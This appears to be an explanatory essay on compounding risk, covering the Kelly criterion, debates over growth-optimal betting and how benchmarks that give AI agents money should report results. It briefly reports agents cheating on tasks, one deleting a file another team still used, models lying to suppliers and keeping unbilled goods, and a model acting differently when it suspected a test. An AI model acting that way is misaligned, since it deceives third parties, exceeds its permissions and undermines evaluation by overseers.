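A low rate of harm per run can still make harm likely over a month of use. If each run independently causes harm with probability q, the chance of at least one case in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)^n

This is the formula for pass@k with harm in place of success. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8 per cent of runs.

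| Model | Cheating rate per run | At least one case in 10 runs | At least one case in 100 runs | Runs for an even chance of one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% | 87 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% | 67% | 63 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | over 99.9% | 9 |

These chances assume that the runs are independent and alike, and they may be neither. Gray Swan's rate is an arithmetic mean over 25 scenarios, so 0.8 per cent could mean a small risk in every scenario, or a 20 per cent risk in one scenario and none in the other 24. In the second case, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs depends on how the operator uses the agent:

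| How the operator divides 100 runs | At least one case | Expected number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| All on one scenario, picked at random | 4% | 0.8 |
| Four on each scenario | 59% | 0.8 |
| A new random scenario for each run | 55% | 0.8 |

An operator who uses the agent for only one kind of work will probably never see it cheat, but has a 1 in 25 chance of seeing it cheat about 20 times. The operator can't tell from the published average which group they are in. The average may also rest on very few cases. Faisal reports that Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times, and a single cheat in a scenario with five runs would be enough to produce a mean of 0.8 per cent.

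Runs can also influence each other. If copies of an agent share notes and one of them records a loophole, the others may use it too. For a given average rate of cheating, this clustering makes it more likely that a month passes without any cheating, but more runs cheat on average in the months when it does occur.

The rate also changes with the instructions and the tasks. When Kouremetis added explicit rules and a warning that cheating would mean automatic failure, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more. An operator whose tasks or prompts differ from Gray Swan's can't assume a rate of 0.8 per cent.

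If each case costs about the same and the operator can absorb it, the expected number of cases is enough for budgeting. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, the expected number is 0.8 per 100 runs, whether or not the runs are independent. If a single case could destroy the business, the operator needs to know the chance of at least one case, which depends heavily on how the cases cluster.

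## Gains and losses that compound: the Kelly criterion

Later gains cannot restore a stake that has been lost completely. A milder form of this problem arises in every period that money stays at risk. When an agent manages a trading account, each result multiplies the balance left by earlier results, so the owner has to decide how much of the account the agent may risk at a time. The Kelly criterion is to stake the fraction of wealth that maximises the expected growth rate, which is the average logarithm of the factor by which wealth changes per period.

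### Deriving the stake

Suppose a bettor wins an even-money bet with probability p and stakes a fraction f of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f.

1. After N bets with W wins and L losses, a starting wealth of V₀ has become V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.
2. Taking the logarithm of the growth factor and dividing by N gives the growth per bet, (W/N) ln(1 + f) + (L/N) ln(1 − f).
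3. As N increases, W/N approaches p and L/N approaches 1 − p, so the growth rate approaches g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).
4. At the maximum the slope is zero, so p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = 2p − 1

At even money, the bettor should stake nothing if p is one half or less. At other odds, the best fraction of wealth to stake is the expected profit per dollar staked, divided by the odds. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) compares bets that all have an expected profit of 14 cents per dollar. If the bettor wins 57 per cent of the time at even money, the best stake is 14 per cent of wealth. If the bettor wins 38 per cent of the time at 2 to 1, it is 7 per cent.

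### A bet won 60 per cent of the time

With p = 0.6 and even money, the formula gives a stake of 20 per cent. The table compares other stakes over 100 bets, with wealth as a multiple of the starting amount.

| Share staked | Growth per bet | Average wealth | Median wealth | Chance of ending with a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | 7.2 | 4.5 | 6% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 50 | 7.5 | 18% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 339 | 4.4 | 30% |
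| 40% | −0.2% | 2,200 | 0.8 | 54% |
| 100% | total loss | 83 million | 0 | almost 100% |

Average wealth keeps rising with the stake, but median wealth peaks at a stake of 20 per cent. Staking half as much still gives about three quarters of the maximum growth. Growth turns negative at a stake of about 39 per cent, so staking twice as much gives slightly negative growth. This is because the growth rate at a stake f is roughly 0.2f − f²/2, by the same approximation of the logarithm as in the formula for the geometric mean. The gain from a larger stake rises in proportion to f, but the loss from variance rises with its square.

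A bettor who stakes everything on each bet has an expected gain of 20 per cent per bet, the highest available. After 20 bets, the bettor's average wealth is 38 times the starting amount, the same as for the volatile agent that doubled its stake or lost 60 per cent of it. But the bettor goes broke unless all 20 bets win, which happens about once in 27,000 attempts and multiplies the starting amount by about a million.

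### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before the bookmakers learn them. If the wire is always accurate, the gambler can stake everything and double the money each time. If some of the results arrive wrong, staking everything still maximises expected wealth, but a gambler who keeps doing so will go broke with probability one.

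Kelly showed that a gambler who stakes the fraction 2p − 1 will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction on the same bets, and stay ahead. The argument assumes that the bets are independent, that the odds and the chance of winning stay the same, and that the game never ends. Kelly left open how the strategy compares with ones that change the fraction in response to earlier results.

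Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), settled much of that question. Breiman considered independent repetitions of one game with a finite number of outcomes, in which the bettor can divide the whole fortune among the available bets. The main results compare the strategy that maximises expected log wealth with every other strategy, including those that change over time:

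- **Wealth.** No rival can end up infinitely far ahead of the log strategy. A rival whose bets don't settle close to it ends up infinitely far behind.
- **Time.** In a favourable game, as the target fortune increases without limit, no rival has a shorter expected time to reach it, apart from some technical exceptions.
- **A target with a deadline.** For a biased coin, other strategies give a better chance of reaching a given target within a fixed number of tosses. Their advantage shrinks to zero as the number of tosses increases.

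*Optimal strategies for repeated games* extends these results to a much wider class of random outcomes. It also shows that the expected ratio of any rival's wealth to the log bettor's is at most 1 after any number of bets. In the 60 per cent bet, someone who stakes everything has 2/1.2 = 1.67 times the log bettor's wealth after a win and nothing after a loss. The expected ratio is 0.6 × 1.67 = 1, even though the all-in bettor's expected wealth is higher, at 1.2 against 1.04 for the log bettor.

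These results are mostly about the long run, and *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* warns that the long run "can be quite long" when the risk is high. Even in the 60 per cent bet, a bettor who stakes 20 per cent has only about a 70 per cent chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10 per cent after 100 bets. It takes roughly 1,050 bets for that chance to reach 95 per cent.

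### Growth depends on accurate probabilities

The growth rate also measures how good the bettor's probabilities are. Suppose the true chance of winning is p but the bettor believes it is r and stakes 2r − 1. A win then multiplies wealth by 2r and a loss by 2(1 − r), so the growth rate is

g = ln 2 + p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

The last two terms are the bettor's expected log score, which is the average logarithm of the probability the bettor gave to what happened. Even-money odds imply a probability of one half, which always scores −ln 2. The bettor's money therefore grows only if the bettor's log score is higher than that of the probabilities implied by the odds.

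A Kelly bettor can correctly believe that the odds are wrong and still lose money. If a bet at even odds has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the bettor believes the chance is 70 per cent, the bettor stakes 40 per cent of their money each time and slowly loses it. The bettor's estimate and the 50 per cent implied by the odds are both ten points off, but the odds have the slightly better log score.

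If the bettor's probabilities are accurate, the highest growth rate equals the rate at which Kelly's wire transmits information. In base-2 logarithms, this is 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). A perfect wire carries one bit per bet, so the money doubles with every bet. A wire that is right 60 per cent of the time carries 0.029 bits per bet, so the money doubles about every 34 bets.

The same holds for bets with several outcomes, provided the bookmaker takes no cut. Kelly found that the gambler should then divide the whole fortune among the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities, whatever the odds. If the gambler assigned the winning outcome a probability of 30 per cent and the odds implied 20 per cent, wealth is multiplied by 30/20 = 1.5.

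### Why practitioners stake less

Bettors and investors usually have to estimate their advantage, and a mistake can be costly. After 100 bets, an estimated win rate of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 5 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent, so the right stake could be anywhere from zero to 40 per cent.

Suppose the true win rate is 60 per cent, and a bettor estimates it from past bets and backs whichever side the estimate favours. The approximation for the growth rate gives these averages:

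| Past bets observed | Growth with the full estimated stake | Growth with half of it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| No estimation error | 2.0% | 1.5% |

When bettors estimate the Kelly fraction from only 25 past bets, estimation error wipes out nearly all their growth if they stake the full fraction, while staking half preserves most of the achievable growth. Bettors who choose the most promising of many bets have a further reason to stake less, because they are most likely to have overestimated their advantage on those bets.

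Even a bettor who knows the exact probabilities may want smaller swings in wealth. Ziemba reports 1,000 runs of a simulation in which a bettor starts with a wealth of 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 per cent of the stake.

| | Full Kelly stake | Half Kelly stake |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | 17,269 | 8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | 18 | 145 |
| Runs ending above 1,000 | 870 | 954 |
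| Runs ending above 100,000 | 166 | 1 |

One bettor who followed the full Kelly rule had lost 98 per cent of their money after 700 favourable bets. Ziemba and MacLean (2011) recommend careful risk control for this reason, although they think the strategy has much merit when investments are repeated many times.

A measure of growth can be too cautious. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* divides the average log growth by its standard deviation and applies this measure to the same 60 per cent bet. The best stake by this measure is zero, which avoids any variation but gives up all the growth.

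### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued in 1971 that a higher growth rate does not make the log strategy right for everyone. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling*, he accepts that the log strategy is "virtually certain" to finish ahead in a long enough sequence. But someone with a different attitude to risk may still prefer another strategy, because how often a strategy finishes ahead does not determine how much the bettor gains or loses when it doesn't.

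The 60 per cent bet shows how large the difference can be. The table gives the best stake for three bettors with different utility functions, and the guaranteed multiple of starting wealth that each would accept in place of 100 bets.

| Utility of wealth x | Best stake | Value of 100 bets at the best stake | Value of 100 bets at a 20% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 38% | 50.5 | 19.8 |
| ln x | 20% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
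| −1/x | 10% | 2.8 | 1.0 |

The most cautious bettor maximises the harmonic mean of final wealth. For this bettor, staking 20 per cent is exactly as good as not betting, however many bets there are, and the best stake is close to half the Kelly fraction. The log bettor is ahead of the boldest bettor 82 per cent of the time after 100 bets and 99.9 per cent after 1,000. The boldest bettor still prefers to stake 38 per cent, because to them the rare huge wins are worth the risk. More rounds don't bring these stakes closer together, so the log strategy never becomes a good approximation for either bettor.

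Samuelson returned to the subject in 1979 with *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, which he wrote almost entirely in words of one syllable. He concedes that the log bettor will, "with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but denies that this is a reason to change his own tastes.

A deadline can also change the best stake. Someone who needs $2,000 tomorrow and has $1,000 and one bet left should stake everything. That gives a 60 per cent chance of success, and any smaller stake gives none. Kelly acknowledged that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich. Samuelson found that for people whose utility has an upper limit, the best strategy usually takes more risk than the log strategy when wealth is low and less when it is high.

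Ziemba calls these points theoretically correct but replies that supporters of the Kelly strategy never claimed it suits every utility function. This leaves a narrower case for the strategy, which suits someone who wants to follow the approach that will probably leave them richest after many rounds and who doesn't give extra weight to rare, extreme outcomes, good or bad.

### Averages over time and over possible worlds

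In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), the physicist Ole Peters argues that the logarithm doesn't come from anyone's taste for risk. In physics, a quantity is ergodic if one system's average over a long time equals the average over many possible copies of that system. Wealth that compounds is not ergodic. In a coin toss that Peters and Gell-Mann studied, each toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. Average wealth across many players grows by 5 per cent per toss, but the wealth of one player who keeps tossing shrinks by about 5 per cent per toss.

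The change in log wealth is ergodic in this game, so its expected value matches the average change a player will see over time. When gains and losses add, the change in wealth itself is ergodic, and a player can maximise the ordinary average. Peters argues that the same person can therefore look bold when results add and cautious when they multiply, without any change in personality. Peters objects that expected utility theory averages over parallel versions of a person, who can't share money with each other.

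The coin toss is bad for a player who must stake everything, but a player who can choose the stake can profit from it. The best stake under Kelly's method is a quarter of wealth, which gives growth of about 0.6 per cent per toss.

Peters cites a Copenhagen experiment in which 18 people received about $150 in each of two settings and made 312 choices between gambles in each. The gambles added or subtracted fixed sums in one setting and multiplied wealth by fixed factors in the other. All 18 became more cautious in the multiplicative setting. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that people's choices shifted from roughly linear to roughly logarithmic utility.

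Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility needs neither parallel universes nor ergodicity. It ranks probability distributions, and it applies just as well to a decision that one person makes once. They also give an example in which the growth rate is a poor guide. A person with $10,000 chooses between two processes that each last three rounds:

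- Process A multiplies wealth by 1/1,000 in every round, leaving a thousandth of a cent.
- Process B multiplies wealth by 10 in each round with a probability of 99.99 per cent, and otherwise by 10^−200,000. It leaves $10 million with a probability of about 99.97 per cent, and otherwise practically nothing.

In base-10 logarithms, the average growth per round is −3 for A and about −19 (0.9999 − 20) for B. Maximising growth therefore means choosing A, which hardly anyone would do. A defender of the growth rate could answer that three rounds are not a long run, and that B's disaster would probably strike within 10,000 rounds. But that answer implies that we can't settle a choice covering only a few rounds by comparing growth rates.

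Doctor and colleagues also question the experiment. The experimenters paid people according to ten randomly chosen rounds in each setting and kept final payouts between zero and about $560, so the gambles weren't purely additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative choices were also harder to calculate, which could itself have made people cautious. The shift in behaviour is striking, but the experiment doesn't establish that people were maximising growth over time.

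*Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* answers Matthew Ford and John Kay, who argued that Peters's approach avoids the problem of uncertainty by working only where no measurable uncertainty remains. The reply rejects this reading but agrees that the criticism would be justified if it were accurate.

Kelly's own explanation doesn't depend on either side's theory. He wrote that the reason for using the logarithm was that logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and that it had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. This explains what will happen to the money in a long game, but the bettor still has to decide whether to aim for that outcome.

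### Geometric rationality

*Geometric Rationality* (Garrabrant, 2022), a series of essays, extends the log average beyond money. It groups Kelly betting with other techniques that maximise a geometric average, including Nash bargaining, a rule for reaching a joint decision by maximising the product of each person's gain over having no agreement. If one option gives two people gains of 90 and 10 and another gives them 45 each, the products are 900 and 2,025, so the rule picks the even split, although its total is lower.

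One of the essays, *The Geometric Expectation*, defines the general average used in these cases, a geometric mean weighted by probability. Garrabrant suggests that people may have evolved to think this way, and that the online community he writes for has moved too far towards maximising arithmetic averages.

Readers pointed out that a geometric average can't handle negative values and depends on where zero is. One commenter considered a coin flip that pays $0.01 or $100. The geometric average of the prizes is $1, which would make the flip nearly worthless. But for someone who already has $1,000, the geometric average of final wealth is $1,048.81, so the flip is worth almost $49. Another commenter explained that the goal is to maximise the whole bank balance, not the addition to it.

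Satisfaction, unlike money, often has no natural zero. The bargaining example is just as sensitive to where zero is set. If the person who gains 90 could have had 40 without any agreement, the gains become 50 and 10 under the uneven split and 5 and 45 under the even one. Their products are 500 and 225, so the rule now picks the uneven split.

A later commenter pointed out that for a single decision-maker, the choice between arithmetic and geometric averages can be a matter of notation, because the geometric average of e^U ranks gambles exactly as the arithmetic average of U does. The proposal is new only when it mixes the two averages, for example by taking each person's arithmetic average over possible outcomes and then a geometric average across people.

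This mixture conflicts with independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that a preference between two options should not change when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Suppose two people want an indivisible prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving it to either person has a geometric average of 0, while a coin flip gives each an expected 0.5, for a geometric average of 0.5. The mixed rule therefore ranks the coin flip above both of its possible results, which an expected-utility maximiser never does. *On The Independence Axiom* defends giving up the axiom and draws on Peters's work. Someone who wants to keep the axiom can treat the fairness of the procedure as part of the outcome.

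Another response, *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?* (2024), concludes that Kelly's argument carries over from wealth to utility if utility has no upper limit, and approximately if current utility is far below the limit. This seems too strong, because people usually can't stake satisfaction they have already had, the way a bettor can stake last week's winnings. A one-off bargain also has no repeated rounds. The geometric average may still be a good rule for dividing things fairly, but it needs an argument about fairness, which Kelly's theorem doesn't supply.

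### When the argument applies

Kelly's argument for the log average applies when results multiply, the bettor's money carries over from round to round, and there are enough rounds for wins and losses to approach their expected proportions. The bettor must also be able to reinvest profits and vary the amount bet.

The second condition fails when the stakes are fixed. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. With the 60 per cent bet, he earns an average of 20 cents a week this way, compared with 4 cents if he bets a fifth of the dollar. A firm is in the same position if it gives an agent the same budget for every job and banks whatever is left.

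Fresh starts have a similar effect even if results compound for a while. Suppose an owner funds 1,000 accounts with one dollar each, and each account makes ten of the 60 per cent bets, independently of the others. Staking 20 per cent each time leaves an average total of about $1,480. If every account stakes everything each time, an average of about six win all ten bets and end with $1,024 each, for an average total of about $6,190. The all-in strategy produces the larger total about 98 per cent of the time. An owner who cares only about the total should therefore use the arithmetic mean of the final balances, even though staking everything leaves nearly every account at zero.

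Pooling reduces the growth lost to variance within each round, as it did for the volatile agent. Suppose 100 copies of an agent make independent bets, each with a 60 per cent chance of winning, then pool their money and divide it equally before the next round. The pool grows by about 4 per cent a round if each copy stakes a fifth of its share, and by almost 20 per cent if each stakes everything. The log of the pool's wealth is still the right measure of its growth, but the copies' wins and losses nearly average out, so the stake with the highest expected return also gives close to the highest growth. If all 100 copies bet on the same event, the best stake is 20 per cent again, because they win or lose together.

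## Scoring agents that manage money

Some benchmarks give an agent money and score it on what it has left at the end. An early loss then leaves less for every later bet or purchase. Most of these benchmarks still rank agents by the arithmetic mean of their final balances. One lucky run can dominate this mean, which also doesn't show how many runs went bankrupt.

### A season of football betting

In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had five language models bet on matches in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season. Each agent started with £220, which the published results rescale to £100,000, and went through 120 matchdays in order. It could build prediction models from earlier results, player statistics and odds. On each matchday it saw real bookmakers' odds and had to place at least one bet, however small, on who would win or how many goals would be scored.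 It then received the results and could update its model.

The reward for each matchday is the change in log wealth, where W_t is the bankroll before the day's bets:

r_t = ln(W_{t+1} / W_t)

Over the season these rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to starting wealth, so an agent that maximises the expected total follows the Kelly criterion.

The five models' average losses ranged from 7.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 89.6 per cent for Kimi K2.5. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing.

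Grady and colleagues consider weak predictions the main cause. On the bets they placed, all five models had worse log scores than the odds, by 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and by 0.080 for Kimi K2.5. A Kelly bettor in that position loses money even at fair odds. These odds were worse than fair because their implied probabilities added up to about 105 per cent, so a bettor with no advantage would lose roughly 5 per cent of every stake.

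In the opening match, newly promoted Burnley played the champions, Manchester City. One Claude Opus 4.6 agent gave Burnley a 40.1 per cent chance of winning, while the odds implied 12.5 per cent. With the agent's figure, the Kelly formula stakes 32 per cent of the bankroll. The agent cautiously staked a quarter of that, £17, but if the odds were right it should have staked nothing. It lost this bet and two smaller ones on the same match, 13 per cent of its money in one day. (It then rebuilt its model to give weight to the odds, and finished the season only 0.3 per cent down.)

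Poor staking made the losses worse. Nearly every model discussed Kelly staking in its reasoning, but in nine of the 25 runs the agent used no principled rule for sizing its bets, and in seven it wrote code for Kelly stakes but never used it when betting. GPT-5.4 discussed the method at length and then staked flat percentages of its bankroll. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a fraction of the Kelly amount, but never managed to call it from its betting program. In that run, it accidentally put 98 per cent of its remaining money on one match. In its only profitable run, Gemini 3.1 Pro calculated its stakes from a fixed £200 instead of its actual bankroll, so its winnings didn't compound.

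An agent that bet one penny on every matchday would have lost at most £1.20, or about 0.5 per cent, and finished ahead of every model's average. One GPT-5.4 agent came close to this policy, placing penny bets on 60 per cent of matchdays after concluding that it couldn't beat the odds.

### Two averages of the same 25 runs

The reward is logarithmic, but the headline results are arithmetic means of percentage returns. The geometric mean return is the geometric mean of the five ratios of final to starting wealth, minus one. Grady and colleagues give most of the individual results, enough to calculate the other columns here, though only approximately for GPT-5.4.

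| Model | Mean return | Geometric mean return | Median return | Worst run | Runs ruined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | about −11% | between −20% and −4% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | −14% | −14% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −100% | −52% | −100% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | −100% | −100% | −100% | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −100% | −89% | −100% | 2 of 5 |

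A single ruined run makes the geometric mean of final wealth zero, so the last three models tie, even though GLM-5 went broke once and Gemini 3.1 Pro went broke three times. The arithmetic mean separates them but describes Gemini badly, because only one of its five runs ended near the average loss of 66 per cent. That run lost 64 per cent, three lost everything and one gained 34 per cent.

The obvious ways to handle ruined runs in a geometric mean produce different rankings. Leaving them out gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a geometric mean return of −30 per cent and moves it above GLM-5, at −42 per cent, because the calculation drops three of Gemini's failures and only one of GLM-5's. Counting each ruined run as ending with one penny moves Kimi K2.5 above Gemini, although Gemini's average final bankroll is more than three times as large.

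The log reward determines how to combine matchdays, because the bankroll carries over from one to the next, but not how to combine the five runs, which each start afresh. An owner who had divided £500,000 equally between the five GLM-5 agents would have finished with about £242,000, in line with the arithmetic mean. An owner who had put one bankroll through five such seasons in a row would have finished with nothing. The agents' stated goal is long-term growth of the bankroll, which fits the second case better, so the headline figure doesn't measure how well they met that goal.

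### Five runs of one season

All 25 runs bet on the same matches. Repeating the season shows how much an agent's choices vary, but every repetition has the same goals, injuries and upsets. This season had 3.28 goals per match, against a historical average of 2.67, and 82 draws instead of the usual 97, so a strategy that favoured draws would have done poorly in all five runs.

A single bet can decide the ranking. GPT-5.4's best run, which gained 34.1 per cent, staked 8 per cent of its bankroll at a time. After ten losing bets in a row, it staked £8.64 on a long shot in Arsenal's match against Aston Villa and got back £86.40. If that bet had lost and later stakes had stayed in proportion to the bankroll, the run would have finished about 28 per cent down. GPT-5.4's average would then have been about −20 per cent, well behind Claude Opus 4.6.

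A skilled bettor's growth is hard to detect in one season. Suppose an agent wins 35 per cent of its bets at odds that return £3 for every £1 staked, an average profit of 5 per cent. It stakes the Kelly fraction, 2.5 per cent of its bankroll, on each of 115 bets, the average number GPT-5.4 placed. It would lose money in more than two seasons out of five, and it would need about 110 independent seasons for its average log growth to be two standard errors above zero. A human with two years' experience of football models gained 5.1 per cent on 39 bets, more than any AI model's average, but this bettor's own probabilities implied a 38 per cent chance of a loss.

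The ranking of the top two models has already changed. In the first version of the benchmark, with three runs per model, Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average loss of 11 per cent, compared with 13.6 per cent for GPT-5.4. In the newer results, Grady and colleagues found no significant difference between the two (p = 0.21). They found significant differences between some other pairs, but warn that their test may overstate significance because the runs share a schedule. The test also compares daily log returns by rank, not size, so a day on which an agent loses its whole bankroll counts only as the lowest-ranked day. The test therefore provides little information about growth.

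A run costs about $2,000 with a model like GPT-5.4. A tester who can afford only five runs would learn more about growth by running the agent once on each of five seasons than by running it five times on the same season. Repeating one season is better for finding out whether the agent behaves consistently under the same conditions.

### Simulated businesses

Money also carries over in a business, though it doesn't always compound. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) gave 12 models $200,000 each to run a simulated start-up for a year. The agent chooses contracts, assigns staff and pays wages that rise with every completed job. About a third of the clients are traps. After the agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows until the deadline is almost impossible to meet. If the company's funds fall below zero, it goes bankrupt and the run ends.

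The ranking uses each model's average final funds over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with $1.27 million and GLM-5 second with $1.21 million. That gap is small compared with the variation between runs. One of Opus's runs ended with $750,000, so the other two must have averaged about $1.53 million.

Kimi-K2.5 ranks above Gemini 3 Flash, although Kimi went bankrupt in one of its three runs and Gemini never did. Gemini averaged $394,000, so Kimi's two surviving runs must have averaged at least about $590,000. An investor who can fund many such companies should prefer Kimi, while someone with a single company and no other savings might reasonably prefer Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average of $103,000 is even harder to interpret, because two of its runs went bankrupt and the third must have finished with roughly $310,000, a decent profit.

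Fourteen of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. If the evaluator scored each bankrupt run as zero and took each model's geometric mean, eight of the 12 models would tie for last place. The geometric mean is undefined for the raw balances because bankrupt companies finish slightly below zero.

The agent's instructions are to maximise funds and prestige "while avoiding bankruptcy", but the ranking gives bankruptcy no penalty beyond the lost money. *CEO-Bench* (2026), in which agents run a software company for 500 simulated days, likewise grades them on final cash and ends the run when cash falls below zero. Such scoring can encourage desperate gambles. If a company has $50,000 left and owes $60,000 in wages tomorrow, doing nothing will bankrupt it, so a very risky bet can raise the expected score and can hardly lower it.

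*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a gentler test, in which agents start with $500 and run one simulated vending machine with a daily fee of $2. It ranks models by mean net worth over five runs and also reports the worst run. Of the models tested, all now long out of date, Claude 3.5 Sonnet led with a mean of $2,218, compared with $907 for o3-mini. But Sonnet's net worth rose in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini's rose in four.

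The ranking also depends on what counts as wealth. Backlund and Petersson counted unsold stock at its wholesale price, as does *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with 20 machines. Sonnet's richest run had accumulated stock instead of cash. Only one Sonnet run, a different one, finished with more than $500 in cash.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores an agent only on its bank balance after a year. The agent has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. If it can't pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added GPT-6 Sol in second place with $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could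 make about $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

The arithmetic mean is easier to defend here than in betting. Cash limits the agent at first, but once it can keep its only machine full, another $1,000 in the bank does little to raise its income, so profits mostly add rather than compound.

Readers can switch the leaderboard to a geometric mean, which could change the order of agents with close averages. Claude Opus 5 averages $11,182 ± $2,094 and Claude Opus 4.7 averages $10,937 ± $1,181. If the ± values are standard deviations, the approximation μ − σ²/(2μ) gives geometric means of about $10,990 and $10,870, so Opus 5 stays ahead. If they are standard errors for five runs, the standard deviations are √5 times as large, which lowers the geometric means to about $10,200 and $10,620 and puts Opus 4.7 ahead.

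Too much caution can also be costly. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 ranked only 12th in November. It suspected it was being tested, bargained weakly, and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

A final balance also doesn't show how the agent made the money, and neither an arithmetic nor a geometric average of balances can correct for that. In the September runs, GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and all three new models lied to suppliers.

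### A contest with real money

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models compete to make the most profit from real businesses they invent. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first round, which began on 30 November 2026. Three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help, and all 15 lost money.

| Model | Average loss | Median loss | Worst loss | Total sales |
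|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $64 | $254 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $134 | $503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $273 | $311 | 1 |

GPT-6.2 Astra won without selling anything, mainly because it spent little. Leaving the money in the bank would have beaten all three models, just as betting pennies would have won the football season. The geometric and arithmetic means rank the models in the same order, since none lost more than about half of its stake. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, which may be better evidence that it could build a business, but 77 hours is too short to tell.

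Ranking agents by final balance favours those with the smallest stakes when everyone loses, and those with the largest when some get lucky. Suppose ten trading agents have no skill and each makes 20 even-money bets on independent coin tosses. Five stake 5 per cent of their money each time and five stake 25 per cent. Every agent's expected final balance equals its starting money.

| Stake | Balance after 10 wins | After 12 wins | After 13 wins |
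|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.98 | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| 25% | 0.52 | 1.46 | 2.43 |

The typical bold agent loses almost half its money, while the typical cautious agent loses about 2 per cent. Yet a bold agent finishes first in about 74 per cent of such contests. With five bold agents competing, at least one will probably win 13 or more of its 20 bets, and a cautious agent would have to win all 20 of its own to beat a bold agent that won 13.

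Suppose all ten agents make the same bets, as models trading in one market might. The bold agents then beat the cautious ones only if at least 12 bets win, which happens about a quarter of the time. When it does, the bold agents take all the top five places, which could easily be mistaken for proof of a better strategy.

The football results show the same danger. Gemini 3.1 Pro went broke in three of its five runs, but it also had the second-best run of all 25. If each of the five models had played the season only once, with its result drawn at random from its actual runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have come first 16 per cent of the time.

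### What to report

A benchmark with compounding stakes needs at least four numbers for each model, because each makes up for a weakness in another. They are the median final balance, the growth rate, the share of runs that end in ruin, and the result of the worst run.

The median shows how much money a typical run leaves and is not affected by the size of rare successes, but it is not affected by rare disasters either. GLM-5's median return would be −52 per cent whether its worst run lost 63 per cent or everything.

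The average growth rate across runs is minus infinity if any run ends with a balance of zero. A tester can instead report the average for the surviving runs, but only together with the share of runs that went broke, because going broke in a bad run removes that run from the average and raises the model's score.

Estimating a ruin rate takes many more runs than benchmarks now use. At 95 per cent confidence, a model that survives five runs out of five could still have a true ruin rate of up to 45 per cent, and one that survives three out of three could have a rate of up to 63 per cent. The tester also has to define ruin. Kimi K2.5's three surviving football runs lost between 78 and 89 per cent, and the worst of them would have needed to multiply its remaining money almost ninefold to recover. A threshold chosen in advance, such as losing 90 per cent of the stake, is more informative than waiting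 for exactly zero. Kimi's worst surviving run would still fall just short of that threshold, so a tester might publish the ruin rate at two or three loss levels.

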